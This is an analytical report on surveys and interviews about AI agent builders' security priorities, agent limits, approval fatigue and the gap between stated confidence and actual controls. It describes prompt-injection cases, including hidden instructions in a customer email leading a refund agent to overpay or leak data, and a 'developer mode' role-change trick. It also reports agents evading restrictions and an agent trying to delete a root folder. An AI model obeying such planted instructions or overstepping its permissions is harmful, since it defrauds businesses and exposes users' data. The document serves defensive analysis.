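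DataRobot also asked what had gone wrong with agents after launch. Hallucination (invented or false output) had affected 59%, failed connections to other software 45%, and jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to ignore its restrictions, 24%. Security was the most common barrier to delivery, but jailbreaking was the least common of the five failures listed. Jailbreaking is only one kind of security failure, and a data leak may go unnoticed for months, whereas customers complain about a wrong answer the same day.

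The Cleanlab survey and the one by Pan and colleagues covered only agents already in use, and in both, performance or cost ranked ahead of security and governance. This fits the idea that priorities change after launch, but both surveys also leave out any team that never launched because of security concerns.

### Large and small firms

LangChain's results show the clearest effect of firm size. Among respondents at firms with more than 2,000 staff, 24.9% named security, ranking it second, after quality and ahead of latency. Only 18% of all respondents, or about 240 people, worked at firms that large, while 49% worked at firms with fewer than 100 staff, so small firms had much more influence on the overall result.

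The published figures also show that at most about 19% of respondents in smaller firms named security. Latency came second overall with 20%, so security can't have been above 20% in the sample as a whole. Large firms made up 18% of respondents, and 24.9% of them named security, which accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of the overall figure. That leaves at most 15.5 points for the other 82% of respondents, or about 19% of them. Security was therefore at least six points more common as an answer in large firms than in smaller ones, and the real gap may well be wider. If size made no difference, a gap of exactly six points would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

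Docker's respondents, by contrast, worked mostly in large firms. 63% were in firms with at least 1,000 staff, and just 1% were in firms with fewer than 100. Among the 21,115 people who answered Stack Overflow's question on employer size in 2026, 30% worked in organisations with at least 1,000 people, and 45% were self-employed or worked in organisations with fewer than 100. Stack Overflow's respondents also volunteered, but their answers suggest that LangChain's mix is closer to the developer population. Docker's may be closer to the companies that spend most on software.

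Firm size probably explains part of the difference between the surveys, but not all of it. Among LangChain's respondents at firms with more than 2,000 staff, security came second, behind quality. At firms with more than 10,000 staff, respondents whose written comments addressed quality named hallucinations and inconsistent output as the biggest difficulty. Security ranks at least one place higher at large firms than at small ones, but that alone doesn't account for the result that Docker and DataRobot report.

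The surveys' respondents worked in different industries, which complicates the comparison. Financial services and insurance account for 48% of DataRobot's sample, while 63% of LangChain's respondents worked in technology and 10% in financial services. In its 2024 survey, LangChain suggested that safety concerns were common in larger companies because they had to follow regulations and handle client data more carefully. That reason would also apply to a small insurer. None of these surveys gives results for small firms in regulated industries, which would help to separate the effect of company size from that of industry.

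### What the sponsors sell

Many survey sponsors find that the main problem is one their own products address. Temporal, which sells software that tracks state, found that tracking state was the biggest obstacle. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools. The survey's main finding was that AI coding agents had shifted the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Progress Telerik's *The State of AI Engineering 2026* (2026) surveyed 862 software professionals and found that companies had adopted AI faster than they had built the governance to manage it, and Progress sells a product for governing agents.

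Docker also offers tools for the problems its survey respondents chose most often, which were security as a barrier to scaling and coordination as a difficulty in building agents. Containers help isolate agents from other systems, and Docker's Compose software helps coordinate the agents' parts. The follow-up paper ends by inviting readers to contact the sales team.

A sponsor can influence a survey's results without falsifying answers, because it chooses the questions and the options. A company that works on debugging will think to ask about it. The sponsor may also attract respondents who share its interests. When LangChain asked which agents people used most in their daily work, custom agents were one of the three main groups of answers, and many of the people who gave them had built on LangChain's own software. These people may care more than most about tracing and testing, and LangChain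 sells tools for both.

When a company's survey finds a need that its own product meets, that is weak evidence of bias. Companies tend to develop products for problems that customers already have, so a real problem would produce the same match. Many products are also broad enough to fit almost any result. DataRobot's report identifies five unmet needs, including cost control and freedom from dependence on one supplier, and says DataRobot was designed to meet all five, so the product would have matched whichever need came first.

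Tray.ai is a partial exception, because it sells integration software but its respondents named security more often than integration. The company's interest is easier to see in how it presented the results, which its chief executive, Rich Waldron, summed up as a "perfect storm of integration complexity and organizational barriers".

The Anthropic–Material survey offers a better test, because two companies with different products summarised the same answers. The five known figures are integration (46%), implementation costs (43%), data access and quality (42%), security and compliance (40%) and change management (39%). Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025) lists integration, data and change management as the "primary challenges". It leaves out cost and security, although both scored higher than change management. Arcade's summary, headed "Integration and Security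 Are the Biggest Barriers to Adoption", lists integration, data and security. It also leaves out cost, which came second.

A model developer has little reason to advertise that its customers worry about cost or security, while a company that connects agents to other systems benefits when people worry about integration and security. The omissions are consistent with those interests, but they may simply reflect that a short summary has to leave something out. Anthropic's full report includes the cost figure.

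Publications without a product to sell can also shift the emphasis. Help Net Security, which covers cyber security, headed its account of Confluent's results "Governance and data quality top the list of agentic AI obstacles", although data quality came third and governance fourth.

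## What reasons do builders give for putting security second?

Surveys show roughly where builders rank security but not why, and interviews give a better idea of the reasons. Pan and colleagues concluded from their interviews that builders currently put quality and correctness ahead of security. In four other studies, researchers asked builders in more detail which risks they deal with and which they leave unaddressed.

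Builders give six reasons for putting security second. They say that an agent that doesn't work isn't worth securing, that controls make agents less capable, and that the risk is small in a restricted setting. Many also don't know the threats, expect a model provider or a security team to handle them, or find security tools too much trouble. Some of these reasons are sound, while others are mistaken beliefs or result from someone else's decision.

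### Who the researchers asked

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed people who develop agents at IBM. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* covers builders of agents that write and maintain software. In *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues studied independent developers, who build and release agents alone or in small teams, without a company's backing. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who build software on pre-trained models from other organisations. Much of that software isn't an agent, and the study's definition of AI safety includes biased and harmful output as well as attacks.

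| Study | Participants | Method | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 35 IBM developers from different product teams | One-hour interviews; each person ranked five risks to their own product | One company, whose staff coded the interviews; everyone had already worked on reducing risks |
| *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* | 20 interviewees in 12 organisations; 80 survey respondents | Interviews from February to May 2026, then an online survey | 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies |
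| Zhang and colleagues | 28 independent developers in China | Interviews averaging 40 minutes | Volunteers, 20 of them from the social network Rednote; only one had a security or privacy background |
| Gao and colleagues | 18 interviewees; 86 survey respondents | One-hour interviews, then a survey | Not specific to agents; only 13 of the 667 people contacted through the model-sharing site Hugging Face took part, and five more came from the researchers' own contacts |

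All four studies rely on what builders said about their own work, and people may give a more flattering reason for skipping a control than the real one. Counts from open interviews include only the people who raised a point, and others may agree with it.

### An agent that doesn't work isn't worth securing

The developers that Zhang and colleagues interviewed mainly wanted a product that worked well enough to win and keep users, and they thought security could wait until they had one. Nine of the 28 said they put off security and privacy work until the product grew or faced a concrete threat.

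Fourteen of IBM's 35 developers similarly prioritized risks that could make the agent do its job badly. One, who was building an agent for IT systems, set a minimum performance level of 80% because an agent below that level would harm the system it was supposed to help.

Public records of AI failures give this reason some support. Gao and colleagues classified all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near-harm from AI. About half involved unreliable models, and 28% involved malicious use. Attacks on AI systems must make up less than 28%, since malicious use also includes people using AI to produce harmful content. But the database covers all kinds of AI, including self-driving cars, and it probably misses many data leaks because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

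Building the agent first and securing it later makes sense while the agent is a prototype running on invented data. Nobody should connect the refund agent to the payment system while it still confuses one product with another, and until someone does, a fraudster has little to gain from it.

This reason is much weaker once real people use the agent, and some of the independent developers already had users. One said that users had asked whether the developers could see their data, and the developers had admitted that they technically could. Postponing some security decisions also creates more work. A shop that builds its agent around a tool that can pay any amount to any card will have to redesign and retest that tool later, when customers already depend on it.

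Developers who put a working product first may still consider attacks. Twelve of the IBM developers prioritized risks that could cause severe failures in production, and one of them was thinking of a malicious prompt that would let an outsider tamper with the agent's tools. Eleven considered the legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations.

### Controls make agents less capable

Teams interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce an agent's performance, even when they recognised the danger. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed," one interviewee said, adding that they dealt with problems as they occurred. Interviewees also described serious incidents in which agents got round a restriction or lost track of their instructions. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 interviewees described this reluctance,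 so it doesn't show how common the attitude is.

Twelve of the 35 people Lee and colleagues interviewed described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance. One said that the more the team limited the agent's tools, the less valuable it became. Six said that extra checks made the agent less cost-efficient because they used more computation.

Some security researchers accept a trade-off between usefulness and security. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) describes this tension as inherent in any defence. Its proposed method lets each developer choose. The model's provider supplies a few special tokens, which the developer puts before the model's input when security matters most and leaves out when the quality of the answers matters more.

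The size of the trade-off depends on the control. If an employee has to approve a refund, the customer waits longer, but capping refunds at the price of the order blocks only payments the shop would never want to make. One IBM developer had an agent that could use both a confidential sales database and Google Search. The team ruled out only using them together, which could have sent confidential data to Google.

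Limits can also improve performance. Fifteen of the IBM developers restricted how freely their agents could adapt, partly to make them more predictable, and ten of the 28 independent developers used fixed workflows to make their agents more reliable. Builders who object that limits reduce performance may therefore already use some limits to make their agents work better.

The trade-off was also not the main difficulty for people building on pre-trained models. Only three of the 18 people Gao and colleagues interviewed raised it. In the survey, 64% agreed that it was a challenge and 14% disagreed, but its average score was the lowest of the 11 challenges listed. The trade-off may be more serious for agents, because a security control can remove a tool the agent needs.

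Builders generally seem to believe that strong controls work. In the survey for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, 80.8% rated enforcing high-risk limits outside the prompt (the written instructions the model receives) as effective. Examples include intercepting the agent's requests to use tools, giving it only the permissions it needs, running it in a sandbox and requiring explicit human approval. The figure probably excludes people who answered "I don't know", since no whole number of people out of 80 makes 80.8%.

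This result makes it less likely that builders neglect controls because they think controls are useless. But it doesn't show that four in five builders use them, or would accept a less capable agent to have them. The interviewees who described the reluctance were also not the people who gave these ratings. Most interviewees worked at large technology companies, while 55 of the 80 survey respondents were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

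This reason therefore holds for controls that remove something users need, but not for security in general, because some of the most useful limits take almost nothing away from legitimate users.

### The risk seems small

Many of the independent developers thought security measures were largely unnecessary for a product with few users. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied instead on restrictions such as read-only access to keep their agents secure.

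The argument that an agent is restricted is stronger than the argument that it has few users. The expected loss from an attack is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the harm it would do. A real restriction reduces the harm, whoever the attacker is. A small user base may make an agent a less attractive target and limits how many people an attack can hurt, but it doesn't protect any individual user. For example, if an agent has access to the bank accounts of its 12 users, an attacker who takes control of it can still empty all of them.

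One of the independent developers described an attack on an AI-controlled character that responded to viewers' comments. A viewer typed "developer mode" and told the character it was now a cat and should meow 100 times, and it immediately started meowing. The attack was funny because the character could only talk, but the same trick would have been expensive if it had been able to issue refunds.

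Builders also judge a risk to be small when they trust their agent's components. Fourteen of the IBM developers considered how robust they thought the model, tools and design were. One worried less about the agent inventing tool calls because the team had adopted an established method for structuring the agent's steps and because, in this developer's experience, larger models no longer made such errors. This reasoning is sound for mistakes, which testing can measure, but less reliable for attacks, because attackers look for cases the tests missed.

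Experience seems to change these judgements. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that the number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Spending more where attacks are more likely makes sense, but a team that has never looked for attacks may conclude that there haven't been any, and so see no reason to look.

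### Builders don't know the threats

Only one of the 28 independent developers brought up prompt injection without being asked, comparing it to older attacks on databases. But eight recognised that people might attack an agent, for instance by using a carefully worded prompt to extract its private documents or instructions. Even when asked directly, 11 didn't know about risks such as model evasion, where an attacker designs inputs that a model will get wrong, or reverse engineering, where an attacker works out how a model operates.

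These 11 may not have missed much they could act on. A developer who rents a model from a large company can do little to stop others from reverse engineering it. Prompt injection matters more, because the developer decides what the agent reads and which tools it can use.

The independent developers worried mostly about harm that users could see, such as false information, copyright problems and unsafe content. One who was building for children pointed out that a curious child might ask how to make a bomb. Zhang and colleagues think these developers confused the limitations of models with security risks. The developers were right to worry about harmful content, which is a serious problem in a product for children, but they wrongly assumed that it covered most of what could go wrong.

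They often improvised their safeguards. Thirteen built their own, such as custom code to encrypt or anonymize data, and largely attributed this to a lack of security training, which left them unaware of existing tools. One wrote an algorithm to detect passwords and rental details in what users typed. Another relied on a promise to avoid looking at users' accounts and chat logs whenever possible. This generally satisfied users, but it doesn't protect their data from outsiders. Thirteen of the 28 also admitted sending user data to outside services or storing it unencrypted.

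Lack of knowledge is a much less convincing explanation at large companies. Fourteen of the IBM developers were concerned that an agent could leak intellectual property or personal information, and ten were concerned that it could expose or damage the systems it was connected to. Lee and colleagues recruited people with experience of reducing risks, so the recruits' coworkers may know less. But the interviewee who talked about running with eyes closed also said that everyone knew it was dangerous.

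Builders who don't know about a threat haven't weighed it against other priorities, so they haven't decided to put security second. The independent developers were mainly mistaken about the risks, but their lack of knowledge also had causes outside their control. They complained that the platforms they used gave them little guidance. Even at IBM, nine developers said agents were too new for their organisation to have established practices or expertise, and one described having "zero resources available".

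### The model provider or a security team will handle it

Ten of the independent developers shifted some responsibility for risks to platforms, model companies or users. One argued that companies like OpenAI had more responsibility because they were bigger. Six had not added their own server-side controls because they assumed that reputable services were secure by default, yet 21 of the 28 developers rarely read documents such as privacy policies before connecting to a service. But one developer said that the platforms' sign-up agreements assigned responsibility to the developer.

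Relying on suppliers is common among more experienced developers too. Eight of the 18 people Gao and colleagues interviewed trusted the companies behind their models to follow good safety practices.

Some of this trust is reasonable. A provider has to protect its own servers, and it can train a model to resist prompt injection, which few of its customers could do themselves. But the provider doesn't know that the shop never wants to refund more than the price of an order. Only the shop can set that limit, and it should hold even when an attack on the model succeeds.

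*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls it "model optimism" to believe that a better-behaved model or stronger written instructions will make an application secure. It also warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that language models can't be secured because none resists every prompt injection. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to the model by giving it vague instructions, or to users who can't fully judge the risks.

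Developers inside a company may expect a colleague to deal with security. Fifteen of the IBM developers described limited ownership of some risks, either because another team had built the component or because they didn't see the risk as their job. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and considered regulation somebody else's concern.

Dividing the work like this can work well. At IBM, a cybersecurity team noticed that an IT agent was trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains all the files on a computer. One of the people Gao and colleagues interviewed stopped whenever the legal or compliance team said no. But dividing the work fails when the other team has different priorities. Another IBM agent depended on a tool whose code introduced a vulnerability, but fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that owned the tool, so the agent's developers had to look for a workaround.

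The belief that a reputable provider makes an agent secure is therefore mistaken. By contrast, the developers with the vulnerable tool knew about the problem and wanted it fixed, but another team's decision prevented it.

### Security takes too much work

Engineering effort was the most common objection at IBM, where 22 of the 35 developers raised it. They had to add controls to the agent's instructions, tool access, memory and communication between its parts, then maintain those controls as new kinds of prompt injection appeared. Nine also mentioned time pressure.

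Thirteen builders said agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and ten struggled to assess the risks. One, working on an agent for legal and compliance questions, said there was almost no way to check whether an answer was correct. A team in that position can't easily tell whether a control has helped.

Another problem is that many controls use language models themselves. Seventeen of the developers worried that such controls were inconsistent, and one developer called them "another point of failure". A shop could add a second model to check the refund agent's decisions, for example, but the checker would make mistakes too. If it wrongly stopped 2% of 2,000 legitimate requests a day, 40 customers a day would have to wait, and some fraud would probably still get through.

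Small teams have even less capacity. Nine of the independent developers said they lacked time, money or computing power. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 83% agreed that a lack of staff made AI safety difficult, and 74% said the same about a lack of money and time.

Better tools would help, but research doesn't always produce the ones builders need. Wang and colleagues compared 59 academic papers with 21 agent systems in production and 26 security plugins. They found that researchers gave little attention to the mechanisms builders used, and that builders didn't use the approaches researchers preferred. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* calls for ready-made protections, such as secure sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple request to another program. Some of the independent developers asked for similar protections, including automatic detection and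 encryption of sensitive data.

Difficulty can also move a risk up the list. The IBM developers tended to rank a risk higher if they didn't understand how to reduce it and lower if the solution looked straightforward. One prioritized leaks of confidential company data because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. This suggests that builders may neglect some controls because they seem easy. For example, they could keep postponing a refund cap because it would take only an afternoon to add.

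Builders are right to complain about the effort that difficult controls take. They can avoid some of that effort by choosing simpler designs, but they usually don't decide how many people their employer hires or which security products exist.

### Which reasons are older than agents?

Builders gave several of these reasons before language models became popular. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations about attacks that deceive, corrupt or copy machine-learning models. All 28 said the security of their AI systems was important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst thought such attacks looked "futuristic" compared with malicious emails and software. Another respondent used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust.

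The shortage of tools is just as old. Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their models. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by counting the three that gave no clear answer as also lacking tools.

One of the 15 people interviewed for an early study, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), also doubted that anyone would attack, because they couldn't see what an attacker would gain. Nine interviewees believed they already had techniques in place that worked as defences.

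In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used interviews to look for causes of missing defences other than practitioners' lack of knowledge, the usual explanation at the time. They identified three main barriers: practitioners lacked motivation and training from their institutions, they couldn't properly assess their own risk, and their organisations' structures and goals favoured other work. Much of what looks like a builder's personal failing may therefore start with the employer.

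Security conflicts with capability more directly in agents than in earlier systems. A defence might make a fraud-detection model slightly less accurate, but the model would still do the same job. But the IBM developers often reduced risk by giving their agents less autonomy, fewer tools and easier goals, which removed some of what made the products agents.

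## Which limits on agents get built anyway?

Few of the builders in Pan and colleagues' survey ranked governance first, but most of the agents they described work under tight limits. Builders usually add these limits to make an agent reliable, and teams said in interviews that security was a by-product. If they are right, builders can rank security low without neglecting it.

### How teams restrict their agents

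Interviewees described four ways of restricting agents to manage security risks. Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access, so the agents could look at data but not change it. One such agent investigates faults in live software, writes a bug report and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. Three teams used sandboxes. One of these teams has an agent that updates old code inside a copy of the live system, and the new code goes live only after it passes automated checks.

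One team put a layer between its agent and the company's production systems. It wrote simplified versions of the production tools, and the agent can call only those. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, so an employee shouldn't be able to use the agent to open a file she couldn't open herself.

These counts add up to 11 but may cover fewer teams, since Pan and colleagues use the same incident-response case to illustrate both read-only access and the intermediate layer. They also list nearly the same restrictions twice, once as protection against security risks and once as a way to cope with unreliable agents. A team that doesn't trust its agent to repair a server has a good reason to give it read-only access, even if nobody ever attacks it.

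Builders also limit how long an agent works alone. Of 60 deployed agents in the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene (95% interval 56% to 79%), and 47% took fewer than five. Interviewees said they set these limits because problems were complex, the agent's planning was unpredictable and long runs took too much time. Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. An insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's cover, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks, deciding only how to do each part. The one team that let its agent explore freely did so inside a sandbox.

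Another common limit is on who uses the agent. Of 67 deployed agents, 52% mainly served the company's own employees. Interviewees said that starting inside the company made mistakes less harmful and kept people nearby to correct them. However, 15 of the 20 interviewed teams built agents for outside business customers.

### Where reliability and security overlap

A limit on what an agent can do works regardless of why the agent tries to exceed it. If a builder caps refunds in case the agent misreads £40 as £400, the cap also stops a fraudster from using hidden instructions to get a larger refund, even if the builder never thought about fraud.

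A control that catches most errors protects less well against fraud than against ordinary mistakes. Suppose the shop adds a check that catches 90% of bad refunds. Losses from ordinary mistakes should fall by about 90%. But a fraudster can send 20 differently worded emails. If each has an independent 10% chance of getting past the check, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A cap inside the refund tool doesn't have this weakness, because no wording changes the maximum the tool will pay.

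With read-only access, the refund agent could look up orders and recommend refunds, but an employee would have to issue them. The agent could still leak data if it writes the replies to customers. For example, an email could contain a hidden instruction to look up another customer's address and include it in the reply, which the agent could do without changing any records.

Leaks are a realistic concern, since 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieved confidential data and 66% took in live input from users. Pan and colleagues don't report how many did both and could also send information out. One healthcare team protected patients' data with a contract that forbids the model provider from training on it, but the contract doesn't stop an outsider from tricking the agent into revealing the data.

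Software practitioners tend to treat read-only access as safe. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1% of 107 respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, yet 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Both preferences can hold only if somebody keeps sensitive data out of the places the agent can read.

A sandbox suits the agent that updates code, because automated tests can show whether the new code works. The shop has no similar way to check whether a kettle really arrived cracked. It can still try out its agent with imaginary money, but a builder who only wants to measure accuracy will probably test it on honest complaints, which won't show how it handles false ones.

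The intermediate layer would help this shop most. The agent could have a tool that accepts only an order number and refunds that order to the original card, instead of a general payment tool. A customer who lies about a cracked kettle might still get £40 back, as they might from a human, but a hidden instruction couldn't get them more than that.

Giving the refund agent the same access rights as the employee who runs it helps less, because it reads emails from strangers. If a manager runs the agent, a hostile email could get it to do anything the manager is allowed to do. The team that took this approach also found it hard to enforce, because its agent could bypass the settings when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. For example, a search tool might be able to read a folder that the employee can't.

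A ten-step limit wouldn't stop the £400 fraud either. The agent needs only three steps to read the email, look up the account and send the money.

### Human checks and logs

People do much of the checking of agents' output. Of 31 respondents with deployed agents, who could choose several methods, 74% used human review, 52% used another language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people check the output. Some sent experts the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest.

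The 74% includes experts who assess answers during development, so it doesn't mean a person approves every action in three-quarters of deployed agents. On some teams, though, the agent recommended actions in production and an engineer carried them out.

An experienced engineer can often see that a proposed repair makes no sense, but a planted instruction may leave a reviewer nothing odd to notice. Suppose the refund agent summarises the fraudulent email as a report of a damaged kettle, with a £400 refund already agreed. The employee sees a plausible request but not the white text in the email. To catch the fraud, she would have to open the order and find the £40 price, which is work the shop bought the agent to avoid.

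Logging is more common than testing. In LangChain's survey, 89% of respondents had some form of observability, and 62% could trace an agent's individual steps and tool calls. Only 52.4% ran offline evaluations, which test an agent on a prepared set of tasks, and 37.3% evaluated its work with real users. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had observability, while 22.8% did no evaluation.

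A builder who cares mainly about reliability has good reason to start with logs, because it is hard to fix an agent without seeing where it went wrong, and a test set takes longer to prepare. LangChain sells tools for both logging and testing, so its commercial interest doesn't obviously explain the gap, although its customers may keep more detailed logs than other builders.

A developer reading the logs would find the £400 fraud only after the money had gone. An offline evaluation could expose the weakness before release if the test set included hostile emails. LangChain's figures cover evaluation in general, so they don't measure how many teams test for attacks.

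### What ready-made agents demand of their users

Many people use agents that another company has built, and they have to set or apply many of the limits themselves. As of April 2026, three mechanisms dominated the 21 production systems and 26 security plugins that Wang and colleagues reviewed:

| Mechanism | Systems (of 21) | Plugins (of 26) | What the user has to do | How the protection weakens |
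|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | 16 | 6 | Choose which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | Users widen the limits as they work and rarely narrow them again |
| Approval during a task | 15 | 4 | Judge individual actions before they happen | Users stop reading the requests |
| Written policies | 14 | 8 | Set rules in advance, in plain language, settings or code | The model may disregard plain-language rules, especially after a prompt injection |

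The counts come from public documentation, so they cover the features that products offer, not how many customers use them. The mechanisms also depend on one another. A wider sandbox means fewer approval requests, but people then see the actions inside it only if they check afterwards. Plain-language policies are the easiest for ordinary users to write but the least dependable.

Too many approval requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop examining the requests. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the point of working faster.

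People seem to behave worse than they say they do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task, the vendor replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

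The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. The low stakes may explain part of the poor result, but they don't obviously explain why it got worse during a session. Fatigue would explain the decline, but so might a change in the mix of testers, because those who clicked through quickly may have reached more requests.

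Fatigue has consequences outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent acted under automatic approval. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it. For example, a developer who approves the command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever that script contains. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

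Asking users for approval less often doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The group with rules received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions it blocked was 20 percentage points lower.

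The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until the agent was working. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Some people may have thought the extra actions were useful. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, since the group had fewer requests to deal with.

### Do the limits last?

Some evidence supports the charitable view that builders needn't rank security highly because they get it through design. Pan and colleagues found that deployed agents took fewer steps on their own than agents in a wider sample that included prototypes, which suggests that builders tighten limits before release. Builders also responded to the greater risk of outside users with especially strict workflows. Interviewees described fixed sequences of actions, a preset choice of documents and compulsory human approval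 at critical steps.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that limits on agents are widespread. It covers nearly a million tool calls from software that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% to be irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications without access to the customers' complete systems.

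The main objection is that a limit built for reliability loses its purpose as the agent improves. Suppose the shop requires approval for refunds above £100 because its agent gets 5% of them wrong. A newer model gets only 0.5% wrong, so the shop raises the threshold to £500. That is reasonable for mistakes, but the old rule also gave an employee a chance to stop the £400 fraud. The lower error rate on honest emails is weak evidence of how the new model handles hostile ones. If nobody recorded security as a reason for the rule, the shop may not realise it has lost that protection.

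Users of coding agents have loosened some limits. In the autonomy study, newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Among the customer-built agents, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

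By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. On 14 August, Anthropic began making automated review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

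This change removed many human decisions, but it may have improved security. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic didn't assign users to these modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to defeat it.

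Experienced users still supervise their agents. They interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Watching an agent and stepping in can work well when a developer can easily undo its changes, but it is less useful for a refund agent, which can send the money before anyone intervenes.

The evidence of loosening comes mostly from people using coding agents and concerns approvals and permissions they can change themselves. It doesn't show that companies have removed read-only access or fixed workflows from the agents they build. Pan and colleagues collected their data only once, so they couldn't track such a change. Outside users are already common, however. Customer service was the most common main use of agents in LangChain's survey, at 26.5%, and Pan and colleagues consider systematic security for higher-stakes external uses unsolved.

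The charitable view is most convincing when the limit is built into the agent's tools, such as a refund tool that can't refund more than the order price. That limit doesn't affect honest customers, so the shop has no reason to remove it even if the model becomes more accurate. Approval rules are more likely to be removed, because they take up staff time on every request and seem less necessary with each month without a mistake.

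## How far do actual controls fall short of stated confidence?

About three in four technology staff at large companies are confident that they could catch a serious failure in an agent, list every agent they run or shut one down quickly. Far fewer say they have the controls that would seem to justify that confidence. These figures are all self-reported and come from Harness' *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026), a survey of 700 engineers and engineering leaders.

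There are other ways to find out whether a control exists. Suppose a manager at the shop says the refund agent can't pay more than the price of an order. Her statement is self-report, and she may be wrong. The agent's supplier may publish a description of the limit, but this disclosure covers only what the supplier wants to make public. An outsider could also examine the payment tool, or send a fraudulent email and see whether £400 leaves the account. Only an audit like this can show that the limit works, but audits are expensive and rare.

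### Confidence and controls in the same survey

The research firm Sapio ran the survey in July 2026 for Harness, which sells software for testing, releasing and securing code. Every respondent worked for an organisation that had at least 1,000 employees and 100 developers and had taken agents at least as far as a live proof of concept. Three-quarters had agents in production.

| Respondents were confident that | Share | Related control | Share who have it |
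|---|---|---|---|
| Their tests would catch a failure affecting production | 74% | A gate that automatically blocks every bad release | 19% |
| They had a complete list of their agents, models and tool servers | 77% | Discovery or inventory tools | 44% |
| They could disable or roll back an agent within 15 minutes | 76% | An instant kill switch | 33% |

Harness found that 41% of respondents were confident but had no tools. That is more than the 33-point gap between the 77% who were confident and the 44% who had tools, because 8% had tools but weren't confident. Another 36% were confident and had tools, and 15% had neither confidence nor tools.

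Respondents with tools to check their list were therefore only a little more confident than those without (about 82% were confident, compared with 73%). If confidence were unrelated to having tools, about 43% of the sample would have been confident and lacked tools, which is close to the actual 41%.

The 41% doesn't prove that these organisations have agents they don't know about. A company with three agents can list them all in a spreadsheet, and discovery software can miss an agent that an employee built somewhere it doesn't scan. Respondents also answered for their whole organisation, and an engineer may not know what the security team runs. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering* that fewer than half of respondents "are able to verify" their inventory, which is a stronger claim than a question about tools can support.

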